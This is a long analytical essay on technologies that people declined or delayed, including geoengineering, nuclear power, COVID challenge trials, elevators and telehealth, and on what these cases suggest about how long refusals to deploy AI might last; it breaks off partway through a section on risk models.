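Stratospheric aerosol injection, the most studied way to cool the planet, would use aircraft to release reflective particles about 20 kilometres up. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023), Heninger estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and that the worldwide benefit would be $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, mostly from avoided climate damage.

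Nobody could collect trillions of dollars, though. Heninger thinks that a coastal city could build levees for the same money or less, and that an oil company would gain little and might lose customers. A large country might have a net gain of about $10 billion a year, which makes it the most likely to act. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, expect the United States and China to be decisive in any large deployment.

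Specialists' figures suggest that Heninger's cost estimate is too low for a programme that would make much difference. *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Tactics and Costs in the First 15 Years* (Smith and Wagner, 2018) puts the average cost at $2.25 billion a year for a programme that starts small, at about $1,500 per tonne. According to SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*, cooling the planet by 1°C would take roughly 12 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, which would cost $18 billion at that price. *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (Smith, 2020) gives the same figure, and Physics World gives $43 billion.

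Depending on the cost, a country acting alone could gain or lose money. If the cooling brought it $20 billion a year and it paid $10 billion, it would gain the net $10 billion that Heninger suggests. At a cost of $18 billion it would gain only $2 billion, and at $43 billion it would lose $23 billion.

Heninger estimates that side effects would cost about $100 billion a year or less. *The social costs of solar radiation management* (Bronsther and Xu, 2025) puts the cost between zero and $809 billion. With the highest estimate of harm and the lowest estimate of benefit, side effects would cancel about four fifths of the gain.

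Climate scientists and environmental groups have held geoengineering back mainly by limiting research. Until 2006 scientists rarely published on the subject, because their colleagues disapproved. Most climate scientists still opposed geoengineering when Heninger wrote, and public funders, who tend to follow their advice, rarely paid for experiments. Campaigners opposed the few experiments that researchers proposed. In 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled a Harvard team's balloon test after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region. In Alameda, California, the city council voted to cancel an experiment on making clouds more reflective, as Breakthrough Institute's *Yes, We Should Try to Control the Weather* describes.

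Researchers now show less restraint about geoengineering than they once did. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a summit on it in Reykjavik (Heatmap, *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026), although hundreds of researchers had earlier signed a call to end public funding for the field. The company Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell to governments (Young, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, 2026). But many US state legislatures introduced bills between 2024 and 2026 to ban or strictly regulate outdoor research on solar radiation modification and its use (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, 2026).

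### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is an easier case to judge because countries that rejected it can compare themselves with neighbours that adopted it. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023) contrasts France with three countries, in each of which a different group rejected nuclear power.

After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, between 70% and 80% of Italian voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three referendum questions, and Italy had shut all four of its nuclear plants by 1990. A later government planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011. Italy still uses some nuclear power through the electricity it imports from France.

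Germany's national government, under Angela Merkel, chose to close the country's reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and the last ones shut in April 2023. Heninger takes his figures from three economists, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, who studied the closure of about half the reactors. They estimated that it added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. They put the gain from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents at $0.2 billion.

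The United States never banned nuclear power, but its safety regulator added rules that made new plants much more expensive. To estimate what the country gave up, Heninger supposes that a fifth of its electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, switched from coal to cheaper nuclear power. At a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour, that would be worth $16 billion a year.

The $20 figure is a rough guess. In one of his calculations, Heninger starts with nuclear power at $150 per megawatt-hour, assumes that construction accounts for 80% of that, and cuts construction costs by three quarters, to roughly South Korea's level. This gives $60, compared with $70 to $160 for coal and $40 to $70 for gas. Replacing gas would therefore save little or nothing. Coal supplied only about a fifth of US electricity by 2022, so the whole $16 billion depends on replacing every coal plant.

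Heninger also estimates that replacing that much coal would prevent 20,000 deaths a year, which is probably far too high for US plants today. Lucas Henneman and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2023 that pollution from US coal plants killed about 1,600 older Americans in 2020, after many plants had closed or installed filters. Heninger's figure fits the early 2000s better. Henneman's team put the toll in those years at around 43,000 a year. Coal then supplied about half of US electricity, so replacing the coal behind a fifth of the country's electricity would have prevented roughly 17,000 deaths a year.

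A power company could collect some of these gains as higher profits from cheaper electricity, but the health gains would go to the people who breathe the air near coal plants.

### Human challenge trials

Human challenge trials test a vaccine by deliberately infecting a small number of healthy volunteers, whereas ordinary trials vaccinate thousands of people and wait for some to catch the disease. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that doing without challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and led to 100,000 to a million deaths. Rick Korzekwa, also of AI Impacts, writes more cautiously in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that the trials might have made vaccines available more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives.

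Nearly 40,000 people from over 160 countries expressed interest in volunteering for COVID challenge trials (Plotkin and Morrison, 2022, *Human challenge trials hold promise for next-generation COVID vaccines*). The British team that eventually ran a challenge trial limited the risk to that of a healthy 30-year-old, whose chance of dying was about 1 in 250,000.

AI Impacts blames the delay on medical ethics as enforced by institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on people. The historian Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, explains it differently. Pfizer and Moderna expected ordinary trials to be faster. Johnson & Johnson paid for a laboratory strain of the virus in case infections became too rare for an ordinary trial, then found it didn't need the strain. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had a strain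 made and a plan written, but its officials worried about the risk to volunteers and to public trust, and never really intended to go ahead.

The dates support Rosenheck. Researchers published the best-known proposal for a challenge trial in late March 2020. Pfizer and Moderna began their large trials on 27 July and had results in November. If a challenge trial had taken a year to prepare, as some experts expected, it would have started in March 2021, after both vaccines were in use. With four months of preparation, it could have started in late July and might have saved a month or two. The British government was keen and spent £33.6 million, but about ten months passed between its first request to explore the idea and the first infections, and that study didn't test a vaccine.

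Even an earlier approval would have helped less than the time saved suggests, because vaccine makers were short of doses for months. AI Impacts' estimate in the trillions therefore looks much too high for the first vaccines. Challenge trials could have been worth a great deal if those vaccines had failed, which was a real possibility when officials were deciding. It is also unclear who would have earned that money. Korzekwa doubts that Pfizer or Moderna would have profited much from selling two months earlier, since demand wasn't changing quickly.

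### Norms, scientists and accidents

Korzekwa thinks that social norms were the main force in these cases, especially when regulators could enforce them. A large company can treat a fine as a business expense, but if Pfizer had infected volunteers against the rules, it would also have lost its standing among doctors, and he suspects that it might not have survived. Regulators had little to gain by approving a risky trial because, like drug regulators, they feared a visible failure more than a missed benefit.

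The public may have been more willing to relax these norms than officials assumed. David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and colleagues found broad support in several countries for faster COVID vaccine trials. Kalla suggests in *Study results show public support for alternative vaccine design* that review boards survey the public instead of relying on a single community member to represent it.

A norm inside a small scientific community can stop a technology before the public hears of it. Before 2006, researchers published only one or two papers a year on geoengineering. Then Paul Crutzen, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published an essay arguing that scientists should study it. By 2009, researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year. One respected scientist could change the field so quickly because it was tiny and most of its members read the same journals.

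Accidents also matter, although Korzekwa isn't sure how much. Opponents of nuclear power often cite Fukushima, and opponents of risky medical research cite the Tuskegee study, in which US officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Both groups might have objected anyway and picked the most memorable example. In Germany, however, Fukushima clearly changed the timing of the nuclear phase-out. Merkel's government had extended the life of the reactors in 2010 and reversed that decision within months of the accident, although Japan has confirmed only one death from the radiation. France kept its reactors after the same accident. Accidents may have the most effect where a movement against the technology already exists, as it had in Germany since the 1970s.

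The number of deaths doesn't explain which accidents people remember. The worst dam failure in history killed about 200,000 people by some estimates, but no country has held a referendum on abolishing dams.

### Construction costs and lost learning

Builders usually get better with practice, so keeping a technology out of use can also keep it expensive. Suppose the cost of a reactor falls by 10% each time a country doubles the number it has built. Going from 10 reactors to 80 takes three doublings, which lowers the cost of the next reactor to 73% of the original. If the country stops at 10, the cost doesn't fall, and opponents can correctly say that reactors cost too much.

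Korzekwa believes that nuclear power costs fell in the usual way until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition slowed construction and left builders with too little practice to keep reducing costs. But US costs rose most during the years when the country was building much of its fleet. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. Too little practice can explain why costs didn't fall, but not why they rose ninefold.

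Heninger attributes the rise in construction costs mainly to regulation, particularly rules that changed while a plant was being built and could force crews to redo finished work. Specialists attribute less of it to safety rules. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues reported in 2020 that more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from engineering, supervision and similar costs outside the reactor hardware. Some of those engineers and supervisors were there to satisfy the regulator, so the two explanations overlap. They also found that later plants of a given design cost more than the first one, although experience would be expected to lower costs.

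Power companies also had financial reasons to turn away from nuclear plants. Interest rates rose in the 1970s and demand for electricity grew more slowly than the companies had expected, so they were cancelling reactor orders even before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

Evidence from other countries doesn't settle the question. Arnulf Grubler found in 2010 that reactor construction costs had risen in France too, despite a supportive government and standard designs, although later official figures pointed to a smaller increase. South Korea kept costs down while it built steadily, which fits the explanation that builders learn from experience. But it had a scandal over counterfeit parts in 2013, so some of the savings may have come from poor checks.

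Experts also disagree about whether the US rules are too strict. The regulator assumes that even a very small dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer. Korzekwa has the impression that most scientists reject this model, but a committee of the US National Academies endorsed it in 2006. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) also responds to the model's critics.

Lost learning better explains what happened later. When construction of two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia began in 2013, American companies hadn't started and finished a new one in over thirty years. The reactors were finished about seven years late and cost more than twice what was planned.

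Geoengineering has a similar problem at an earlier stage. Opponents of outdoor experiments argue that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but showing that would require outdoor experiments.

### A wider survey of restraint

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists dozens of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, many of them military. Safety and ethical concerns explain only some of these cases.

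| Cause | Maas's example | Is it a refusal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody thought of it | The flying shuttle, introduced in 1733 after thousands of years of weaving | No, weavers had nothing to decline |
| Confusion about the law | Mechanised sawmills in England, which people wrongly believed Parliament had banned | No, investors thought they had no choice |
| Rivalry among officials | OGAS, a planned Soviet computer network | Unclear, since nobody built it |
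| Treaties | US weather control programmes of the Vietnam era | Possibly, but it is unclear how well they worked |
| Taste | Early electric cars | Doubtful |

Maas argues that even a long list misses many cases of restraint, because people forget technologies that were never built. Most people have heard of the hydrogen bomb, but few know that the physicist Edward Teller also had plans for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Some abandoned projects left no public record. When historians do find an abandoned project, they may assume that it could never have worked and that its backers would otherwise have raced to finish it.

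Maas is probably right that many refusals have been forgotten. But bad ideas are forgotten too, so the forgotten projects could include far more failures than refusals. Some of the remembered cases also look less like restraint when examined closely. Project West Ford, which Maas says the United States abandoned, put half a billion copper needles in orbit in 1963 to reflect radio signals. The needles worked, but communications satellites soon did the job better.

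### Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes

Nuclear weapons are Maas's strongest example. He counts between 31 and 38 programmes that states undertook or considered, and says most were abandoned. Ten countries are known or widely believed to have built the bomb, so by his count 21 to 28, or roughly 70%, stopped before building one. South Africa, one of the ten, later dismantled its six weapons.

The states that stopped did so for very different reasons. Sweden did serious work on a bomb after 1945 but gave it up in the 1960s. The plan had divided the governing party, and military leaders came to think the money would be better spent elsewhere. South Korea backed down in the 1970s under pressure from the United States, whose troops protected it. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and inspectors dismantled what remained of Iraq's programme after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2003 Libya traded its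 programme, which had not got very far, for better relations with the West.

Iraq was forced to stop, and Libya gave up a program that had not yet produced a working weapon. South Korea had a reason to want the bomb but a stronger reason to keep its alliance with the United States. Sweden is the best candidate for a refusal, since it probably could have built a weapon. The 70% figure therefore shows that states often stop pursuing nuclear weapons, but a much smaller share turned down a bomb that they could have built and would have benefited from.

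### Why these cases may not show restraint

A sceptic can accept nearly all of these facts and still believe that people build whatever pays. The decline of early electric cars, for example, fits that view. Maas notes that they once had as large a share of the US market as petrol cars, and attributes their decline to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. But the batteries of the time were heavy and ran down quickly, and there were few places to charge them outside cities. In 1912 an electric roadster cost about $1,750, while a petrol car could cost $650. For a buyer who wanted to travel 100 miles, range and price were reason enough to choose petrol.

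In other cases the technology had real benefits, such as a cooler climate or clean air, but no government or power company could charge the people who benefited. Korzekwa calls this uncertainty about who would profit the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. He also isn't surprised that nobody has deployed geoengineering, since the costs of warming are not yet very high.

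Another weakness is how AI Impacts and Maas found their cases. AI Impacts began by brainstorming, asking people and searching for examples of restraint. The same list of 20 genuine refusals could come from 40 tempting technologies or from 2,000, so the refusal rate could be 50% or 1%. Finding more forgotten refusals wouldn't solve this unless somebody also counted the tempting technologies that people went on to use.

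The count of nuclear weapons programmes is more useful here, because it includes the states that went ahead. Researchers could do the same for other technologies by starting from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as all the new weapons a defence ministry considered in 1960. They could then check which worked, which were built and why the others weren't.

The sceptic's claim that people build whatever pays is impossible to disprove, because anyone can decide after a technology is abandoned that it wasn't worth having. Applying the same test to every case reduces the temptation to judge in hindsight.

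### Which cases pass the four-part test

The first three parts of the test are enough to sort these decisions.

| Decision | Does it work? | Is it open to the decider? | Does the decider gain? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooling the planet with aerosols | Not shown | No suitable aircraft | Uncertain | Not a refusal |
| Small outdoor aerosol experiments | Probably | Mostly | Yes, in knowledge | Refusal by some funders and authorities |
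| New US reactors | Yes | Yes | Not at current costs | Not a refusal by power companies |
| Keeping Germany's reactors open | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refusal |
| COVID challenge trials by Pfizer and Moderna | Not ready in time | With approval | No | Not a refusal |
| A fast backup challenge trial by the NIH | Probably | With approval | Yes, as insurance | Borderline |
| A Swedish nuclear bomb | Probably | Yes, before the 1968 treaty | Disputed | Borderline |
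| Early electric cars | On short trips | Yes | Not for most buyers | Not a refusal |

Germany's closure of its nuclear reactors is the clearest refusal. The reactors already existed, so the high cost of building new ones was irrelevant, and the resulting increase in operating costs was eight times the estimated benefit. Defenders can reply that this estimate leaves out the relief of people who feared living near a reactor. That fear was real, but the adoption rule counts it in S, the social cost, and the test is meant to find technologies that people turn down because of S.

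Geoengineering does not meet the feasibility criterion. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, writes that after six decades nobody can say whether the world could ever use aerosol injection responsibly. SRM360 estimates that developing and building the aircraft for 1°C of cooling would take at least two decades. Small experiments are feasible, because they need only modified planes or balloons. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* puts the cost of a four-to-eight-year phase of small outdoor tests at $70 million to $150 million, which a government that spends billions on climate policy could afford. Some funders have rejected experiments because they thought the science was poor or the money better spent elsewhere, but those decisions are not refusals in the sense used here.

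A US power company would not gain from building new reactors. A 2020 comparison that Heninger cites put new nuclear power at $129 to $198 per megawatt-hour and gas at $44 to $73. If much of the difference comes from unnecessary rules, the government is refusing nuclear power on everyone's behalf, but if it comes from poor management and lost skills, nobody is refusing it. The evidence on construction costs suggests that both contribute.

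The NIH's case is harder to judge. It had the staff and the money, and a challenge trial would have been valuable if the first vaccines had failed. But the agency did make some preparations, and Britain's experience suggests that even an eager government would have needed most of a year.

### How far AI shares the features that helped restraint

Korzekwa and Maas both ask what their cases imply for AI, and both find reasons to expect less restraint.

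| What helped restraint | Where it helped | Does AI share it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment that is hard to hide | Reactors, and aerosol flights, which would number about 4,000 in the first year | Partly. Data centres are large, but one training a dangerous model can look like one updating a search engine |
| A small research community | Geoengineering before 2006 | No |
| No income until the whole project works | Many abandoned weapons | No. Developers can sell each version on the way |
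| One institution in control | State weapons programmes | No. Several companies and countries compete |
| Public aversion | Nuclear power | Partly, and it varies by use |
| Approval by people who don't share the profit | Medical trials and reactors | In some fields, such as medicine and driverless taxis |

The most important difference is probably that AI can earn income while it is still being developed. An AI company can sell this year's chatbot while it works on next year's, whereas a country that has spent ten years on a nuclear-powered aircraft has nothing to sell until the aircraft flies, so cancelling it affects few customers. Korzekwa expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and points to the $10 billion that Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2023.

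Limits on use may have slowed the development of nuclear power, but it is unclear whether they would slow AI. A power company learns to build reactors cheaply by building them, while an AI laboratory can learn a great deal from tests on its own computers. A ban on customer use might therefore reduce the laboratory's income and feedback without stopping its research.

These differences apply most to AI development as a whole. Individual uses can be much closer to the older cases. A hospital that wants an AI to prescribe drugs needs permission from a regulator that won't benefit from the savings, and the AI's mistakes will be public. If a driverless taxi kills a child, a city can ban the service the next day, much as Germany turned against its reactors after Fukushima, though the company can go on improving the software somewhere else.

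## How refusals end

A city that bans driverless taxis after an accident might let them back within a year or keep them out for a generation, depending on why it banned them and whether that reason goes away. Older refusals give some idea of what to expect if their dates are right, but accounts of the best-known example usually get the dates wrong.

### Elevators without operators

In the American radio story *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, Henn (2015) reported that engineers created a driverless elevator in 1900 and that passengers hated it. In his account, people took more than 50 years to become comfortable with it, and a 1945 strike by New York's operators pushed building owners to demand a change. Passengers were afraid, but refusal doesn't account for most of those 50 years.

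Inventors developed push-button control between 1886 and 1895, largely for private houses, according to *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series in Elevator World by the architectural historian Lee Gray. The early cars answered one call at a time, so everyone else had to wait. In the mid-1920s the manufacturer Otis introduced a system that collected all the passengers going the same way. It suited apartment houses, where running two elevators day and night took four operators and cost about $4,000 a year. But passengers still had to open and close the doors themselves, and Gray notes that busy buildings typically didn't use the system. Some had cars that an operator ran at rush hour and passengers ran the rest of the day.

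In *The Evolution of Elevators*, Otis engineer Nichols dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless elevator to 1950, in an office building in Dallas. Nichols presumably means the first modern one, since people had been running push-button elevators at home for half a century. Otis said that another of its systems, in Evanston, Illinois, was the first to make self-service practical in busy office buildings, and that it cost only 2.5% more to install than operator-run elevators (Time's *Goods & Services*).

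The refusal began around 1950, when owners bought automatic elevators but kept paying people to run them. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* recounts a 1954 New Yorker report that this would continue until owners were convinced that tenants were "brave enough to do their own button pushing". To reassure passengers, Westinghouse introduced a recorded voice in the summer of 1954 that asked them to press a button for their floor and explained how to undo the emergency stop if they hit it by mistake. Otis brought out its own version a year later.

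The strike is a poor explanation for the switch to automatic elevators. It lasted six days and kept about 1.5 million people from work, but office elevators couldn't run without an operator at the time, according to the union's own account, 32BJ SEIU's *Our History*, so owners had nothing to switch to. The number of US elevator operators also kept rising, from 87,000 in 1940 to 97,000 in 1950, before falling to 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970 (Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex*). The strike may have made owners more eager to buy automatic elevators once they could.

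Wages probably mattered more. In 1963 the Empire State Building planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic elevators, dismiss 65 operators and recover the money within five years, according to Realtime 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). That implies a saving of at least $6,150 a year per operator. By then the union counted 10,000 operators in New York, down from 35,000 in 1950. In new office buildings the refusal seems to have lasted about ten years. Older buildings took longer, but much of that delay came from having to replace elevators that still worked, rather than from refusal. By 1991 perhaps five or six buildings in Los Angeles still had operators (Los Angeles Times' *When You Need a Lift*).

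### Consultations by video

By about 2010, a patient with a laptop could talk to her doctor by video at almost no cost. But Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, generally paid for such calls only if the patient lived in a rural area and went to a clinic to make them, which removed most of the convenience. The refusal came from Congress, which wrote the payment rules and feared, among other things, that easy calls would lead to more visits and higher spending. Doctors who declined to work unpaid weren't refusing a usable capability, since they had nothing to gain from it.

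In March 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic made waiting rooms dangerous, and Medicare started paying for calls from home. *Telehealth and Outpatient Utilization* tracks the share of ordinary consultations under traditional Medicare that were remote. That share rose from 0.1% before the pandemic to 41% in April 2020, then settled between 5.7% and 7% in 2023 and 2024, around 60 times its old level.

The danger and the payments arrived together, so the 2020 figures can't show which mattered more. The later figures are more helpful because by 2023 patients could safely see a doctor in person again, but Medicare was still paying for calls. The calls that stopped were presumably those made to avoid infection, and those that continued probably depended on the payments and on habits formed in 2020. A lack of equipment doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. In a survey by KFF, a health policy organisation,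 18% of Medicare patients with a regular source of care said that their provider had offered remote appointments before the pandemic, when hardly any visits took place that way.

The remaining use of telehealth is very uneven, because a therapist can do most of her job by talking but a surgeon has to examine people. Remote visits account for 44% of mental health care, 9% of primary care, and about 1% of care in the specialties that use them least, according to the U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *With telehealth coverage on the brink*. The American Medical Association found that 52.5% of physicians in 2024 worked in practices that used telehealth to manage chronic disease, up from 9.9% in 2018. By that measure the refusal is over, although patients still make most visits in person.

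Congress's fear of extra visits looks exaggerated so far. Monthly consultations per 1,000 patients rose only from 906.8 before the pandemic to 918.6 after it. Even so, Congress made only some of the new telehealth rules permanent, including many for mental health (HHS, *Telehealth and Medicare*, 2024). The others expire unless Congress renews them, so the refusal could return if it fails to pass a bill. They lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025, during a government shutdown.

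### The seat-belt interlock

US regulators tried to force people to wear seat belts. From 15 August 1973, every new 1974-model car had to have an interlock, which let the engine start only if the driver was seated and the belts were either latched or pulled out more than four inches. The National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004) explains that the interlock was meant to stop drivers from buckling the belt behind them or tying a knot in it, as they could do to defeat the reminders in earlier cars.

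The seat belt interlock, which kept a car from starting unless belts were fastened, made more people buckle up. The researcher Leon Robertson found in 1975 that nearly 60% of drivers in cars with the interlock wore their belts, compared with fewer than 30% in the previous year's models. But the interlock also infuriated people, because a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. Congress ended the requirement in October 1974, after 14 months. President Ford signed the change as part of a road safety law, and noted in his statement that more than 56,000 people had died on US highways the year before (White House, *Statement by the President*, 1974).

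In the old wording, which the U.S. Code preserves, Congress said that a safety standard could not "require or allow" a manufacturer to comply by using an interlock, or a buzzer that ran for longer than eight seconds. People often call this a ban on the interlock, but carmakers could still add one as an extra. Few had any reason to, because it would annoy their customers.

Ten years later, states began using laws to get people to buckle up. New York became the first to require adults to wear seat belts in 1984, and every state except New Hampshire eventually followed. About nine in ten Americans in front seats now wear one, up from roughly one in seven in the early 1980s. Drivers who ignore these laws risk a fine, but their cars still start. In 2012 Congress dropped the limit on buzzers and let carmakers use an interlock to meet a standard, but regulators still can't require one (U.S. Code's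 *Title 49, §30124*). In 2019 Chevrolet announced a much gentler version for teenage drivers, which keeps the car in park for up to 20 seconds if the driver hasn't buckled up.

Under its new rule, Medicare paid for something many patients and doctors already wanted, whereas the interlock rule imposed a device on people who hadn't accepted it. Such a mandate can set a technology back. Without the interlock rule, Congress would have had no reason to pass a restriction that has now lasted more than 50 years.

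### What changes the decision

| | Feasible from | Why people declined | What changed | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operatorless elevators in busy offices | About 1950 | Nervous passengers | Reassuring design, savings on wages | Nearly all elevators |
| Medicare consultations by video | About 2010 | Payment rules | The pandemic and a new payment rule | About 6% of visits |
| Seat-belt interlock | 1973 | Annoyance and faults | State laws achieved the aim without it | Almost no interlocks, but most people wear belts |

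A crisis can suddenly end a refusal by making the old method dangerous or impossible, which raises B, the benefit of the new one. When the crisis passes, B falls again, and so does use, unless something else has changed. Use among Medicare patients might have fallen back to 0.1% if the payments had stopped in 2021.

Unlike a price cut, a redesign can address the objection itself. The talking elevator, for example, was meant to make riding it more socially acceptable. But a redesign helps only if it deals with what people dislike. Adding encryption let Microsoft bring Recall back to market, but it did nothing for users' friends, whose messages still appear in Recall's screenshots.

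A rival's launch puts pressure on a company to release what it has held back, as when Google released LaMDA in response to ChatGPT. Hospitals face less of this pressure because a patient with chest pains doesn't choose a hospital for its software. A change in payment or liability is more likely to affect them, and it can come quickly. Utah let an AI renew prescriptions by relaxing its rules for one company, without waiting for other states to agree.

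Refusals end most slowly when the people who object leave and others take their place. Suppose 20% of a clinic's patients would accept an AI doctor, 80% of new patients would, and newcomers replace 5% of the patients each year. If nobody changes their mind, acceptance takes between 13 and 14 years to reach half. It may never reach half, because the young don't always like a technology more than the old do. In WRITER's survey of office workers, the youngest were the most likely to admit to sabotaging their company's AI plans.

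### Updates and default settings

Parts of this process could go faster for AI. Installing new elevators in the Empire State Building took about two years, but a software company can add a feature to millions of phones in an evening. It can also turn the feature on by default, so that people who don't want it have to turn it off.

In a hypothetical email program with 100 million users, 20 million want its AI to draft their replies, 20 million dislike the idea enough to turn it off, and 60 million don't care much either way. If the feature is off by default, 20 million people have it on. Turning it on by default raises that number to 80 million without changing anyone's opinion.

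Real defaults are powerful too, though less so than in this example. In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults, on subjects from pensions to organ donation, and found that making an option the default raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points on average. The effect varied a lot, and a few studies found none.

There is less evidence on AI features. Apple began turning on its Apple Intelligence features by default in January 2025, but no major company seems to publish how many people turn such features off. As a rough comparison, Google reported in July 2025 that AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results without anyone asking, had 2 billion monthly users, while AI Mode, which people have to choose, had 100 million. AI Mode was newer and available in far fewer countries, so the default explains only part of the difference. Google also gave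 people no setting to turn the summaries off, and someone who scrolls past one may still count as a user.

People can't decline a feature if they don't know they have the choice. In October 2025 Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft over how it added Copilot to home subscriptions and raised their price. The regulator alleged that Microsoft had told about 2.7 million customers to accept both changes or cancel, when a cheaper plan without Copilot was available to those who started to cancel. If the allegation is right, many of those customers were paying for AI they might have refused.

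Turning a feature on by default therefore raises usage before people stop objecting to it. Defaults also have little effect on institutions. A bank that fears paying for an AI agent's mistakes won't forget to block it, and a company's IT department can turn a feature off for the whole staff. Updates can remove features as quickly as they add them. Microsoft used a single update to stop everyone from asking Copilot to rank colleagues in a meeting.

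### What could make a refusal last

Laws tend to outlive the circumstances that produced them because repealing them takes time and votes. A law prompted by complaints about a 1974 car still limits what regulators can require in 2026. When a restriction has an expiry date, its supporters have to act to keep it. The dockworkers' ban on fully automated terminals runs out in September 2030 unless the union negotiates another one.

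A technology can survive an accident that finishes one of the companies developing it. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, 14 months after one of them dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, but Waymo continued to expand. If Cruise had been the only company with driverless taxis, the refusal might have lasted much longer, especially if its engineers had moved to other work and lost their skills, as reactor builders did.

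Objections on principle should last longest. The follow-up study of moral opposition to AI supports this, because people's views still predicted who would avoid AI 573 days later, even though the systems had presumably improved. But nobody knows whether such objections would last a decade.

### How long to expect a refusal to last

The elevator and video call refusals are famous partly because they ended, and refusals that continue make less interesting stories. These two cases are therefore weak evidence that refusals usually last about ten years.

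Studying only the refusals that have ended can greatly understate how long refusals last. Suppose 100 refusals begin in the same year and each has a 5% chance of ending in any given year. After ten years about 40 have ended, and those lasted about five years on average, but the true average for all refusals is 20 years. Dividing the total years of all 100 refusals so far, including those still going, by the number that have ended gives the right average, (40 × 5 + 60 × 10) ÷ 40 = 20 years. Nobody has a list of AI refusals complete enough for this calculation, so any typical duration a forecaster quotes is a guess.

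The histories are more useful for judging how quickly and how widely use will spread. Once the main obstacle is gone, use can jump within weeks, as it did in 2020, so a slow trend beforehand is a poor guide to what follows. A forecaster would do better to ask what is holding up a particular use and when that might change, for example when a contract expires or a legislature next votes on payment.

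When people stop refusing an AI system, the change will probably be partial. The economist James Bessen found that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, the elevator operator, according to Quartz's *Over the last 60 years automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation*. Video consultations are probably a better guide than the elevator operator, since they took over nearly half of mental health visits but about 1% of those in some other specialties.

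## Risk models that assume capability leads to deployment

Nobody has a reliable figure for how long AI refusals last, so a forecaster may leave them out and reason straight from what AI will be able to do. That shortcut rests on an argument with three premises, which people seldom write out in full:

1. Somebody gains from deploying each powerful capability.
2. Those who gain will deploy it, or will lose to others who do.
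3. Deployment follows soon enough to matter.

If all these assumptions hold, the date a capability arrives is a good guide to when its effects will follow. Otherwise, forecasters also have to estimate who will refuse to deploy it and for how long. Deployment includes a laboratory's internal use of its own system, so a model may already be deployed even if no customer can buy it.

### Whether somebody always gains

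The claim about gains is easy to satisfy because only one party has to gain. AI that reads scans without a radiologist may cost radiologists their fees, but it could save an insurer money. A general-purpose model has hundreds of millions of potential users, so a use that is worthless to nearly all of them may still benefit a few.

Whether powerful capabilities always get deployed depends on what "powerful" means. If it means that somebody would profit from using the capability, the claim is true by definition and can't support a forecast. If it means that the capability would have large effects on the world, the claim can be false. Geoengineering may be an example, because nobody could charge all the people who would benefit. A government could pay on their behalf, so the claim fails only when nobody with a budget represents them.

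The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a related principle, the technological completion conjecture, in his 2009 essay *The Future of Humanity*. It holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. Bostrom set no deadline and acknowledged that the conjecture would be false if one of those capabilities depended on a technology that people could develop but never did.

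Bostrom's conjecture is about obtaining a capability, not using it, so it is consistent with Germany obtaining nuclear power and then shutting its reactors. Delay can also be worthwhile even if the conjecture is true. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, because the order in which they arrive can matter a great deal. If a vaccine takes eight years to develop, a ten-year delay in the ability to make the disease in a laboratory could save everyone the vaccine protects.

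### Whether those who refuse lose

In his 2015 article *On Technological Determinism*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a reason to expect that those who refuse a technology will lose to rivals who adopt it. States and firms choose technologies for many reasons, but rivals tend to conquer, outsell or absorb those whose choices leave them weak. Over time, most of the survivors are those that adopted whatever brought military and economic power, even if nobody wanted this outcome.

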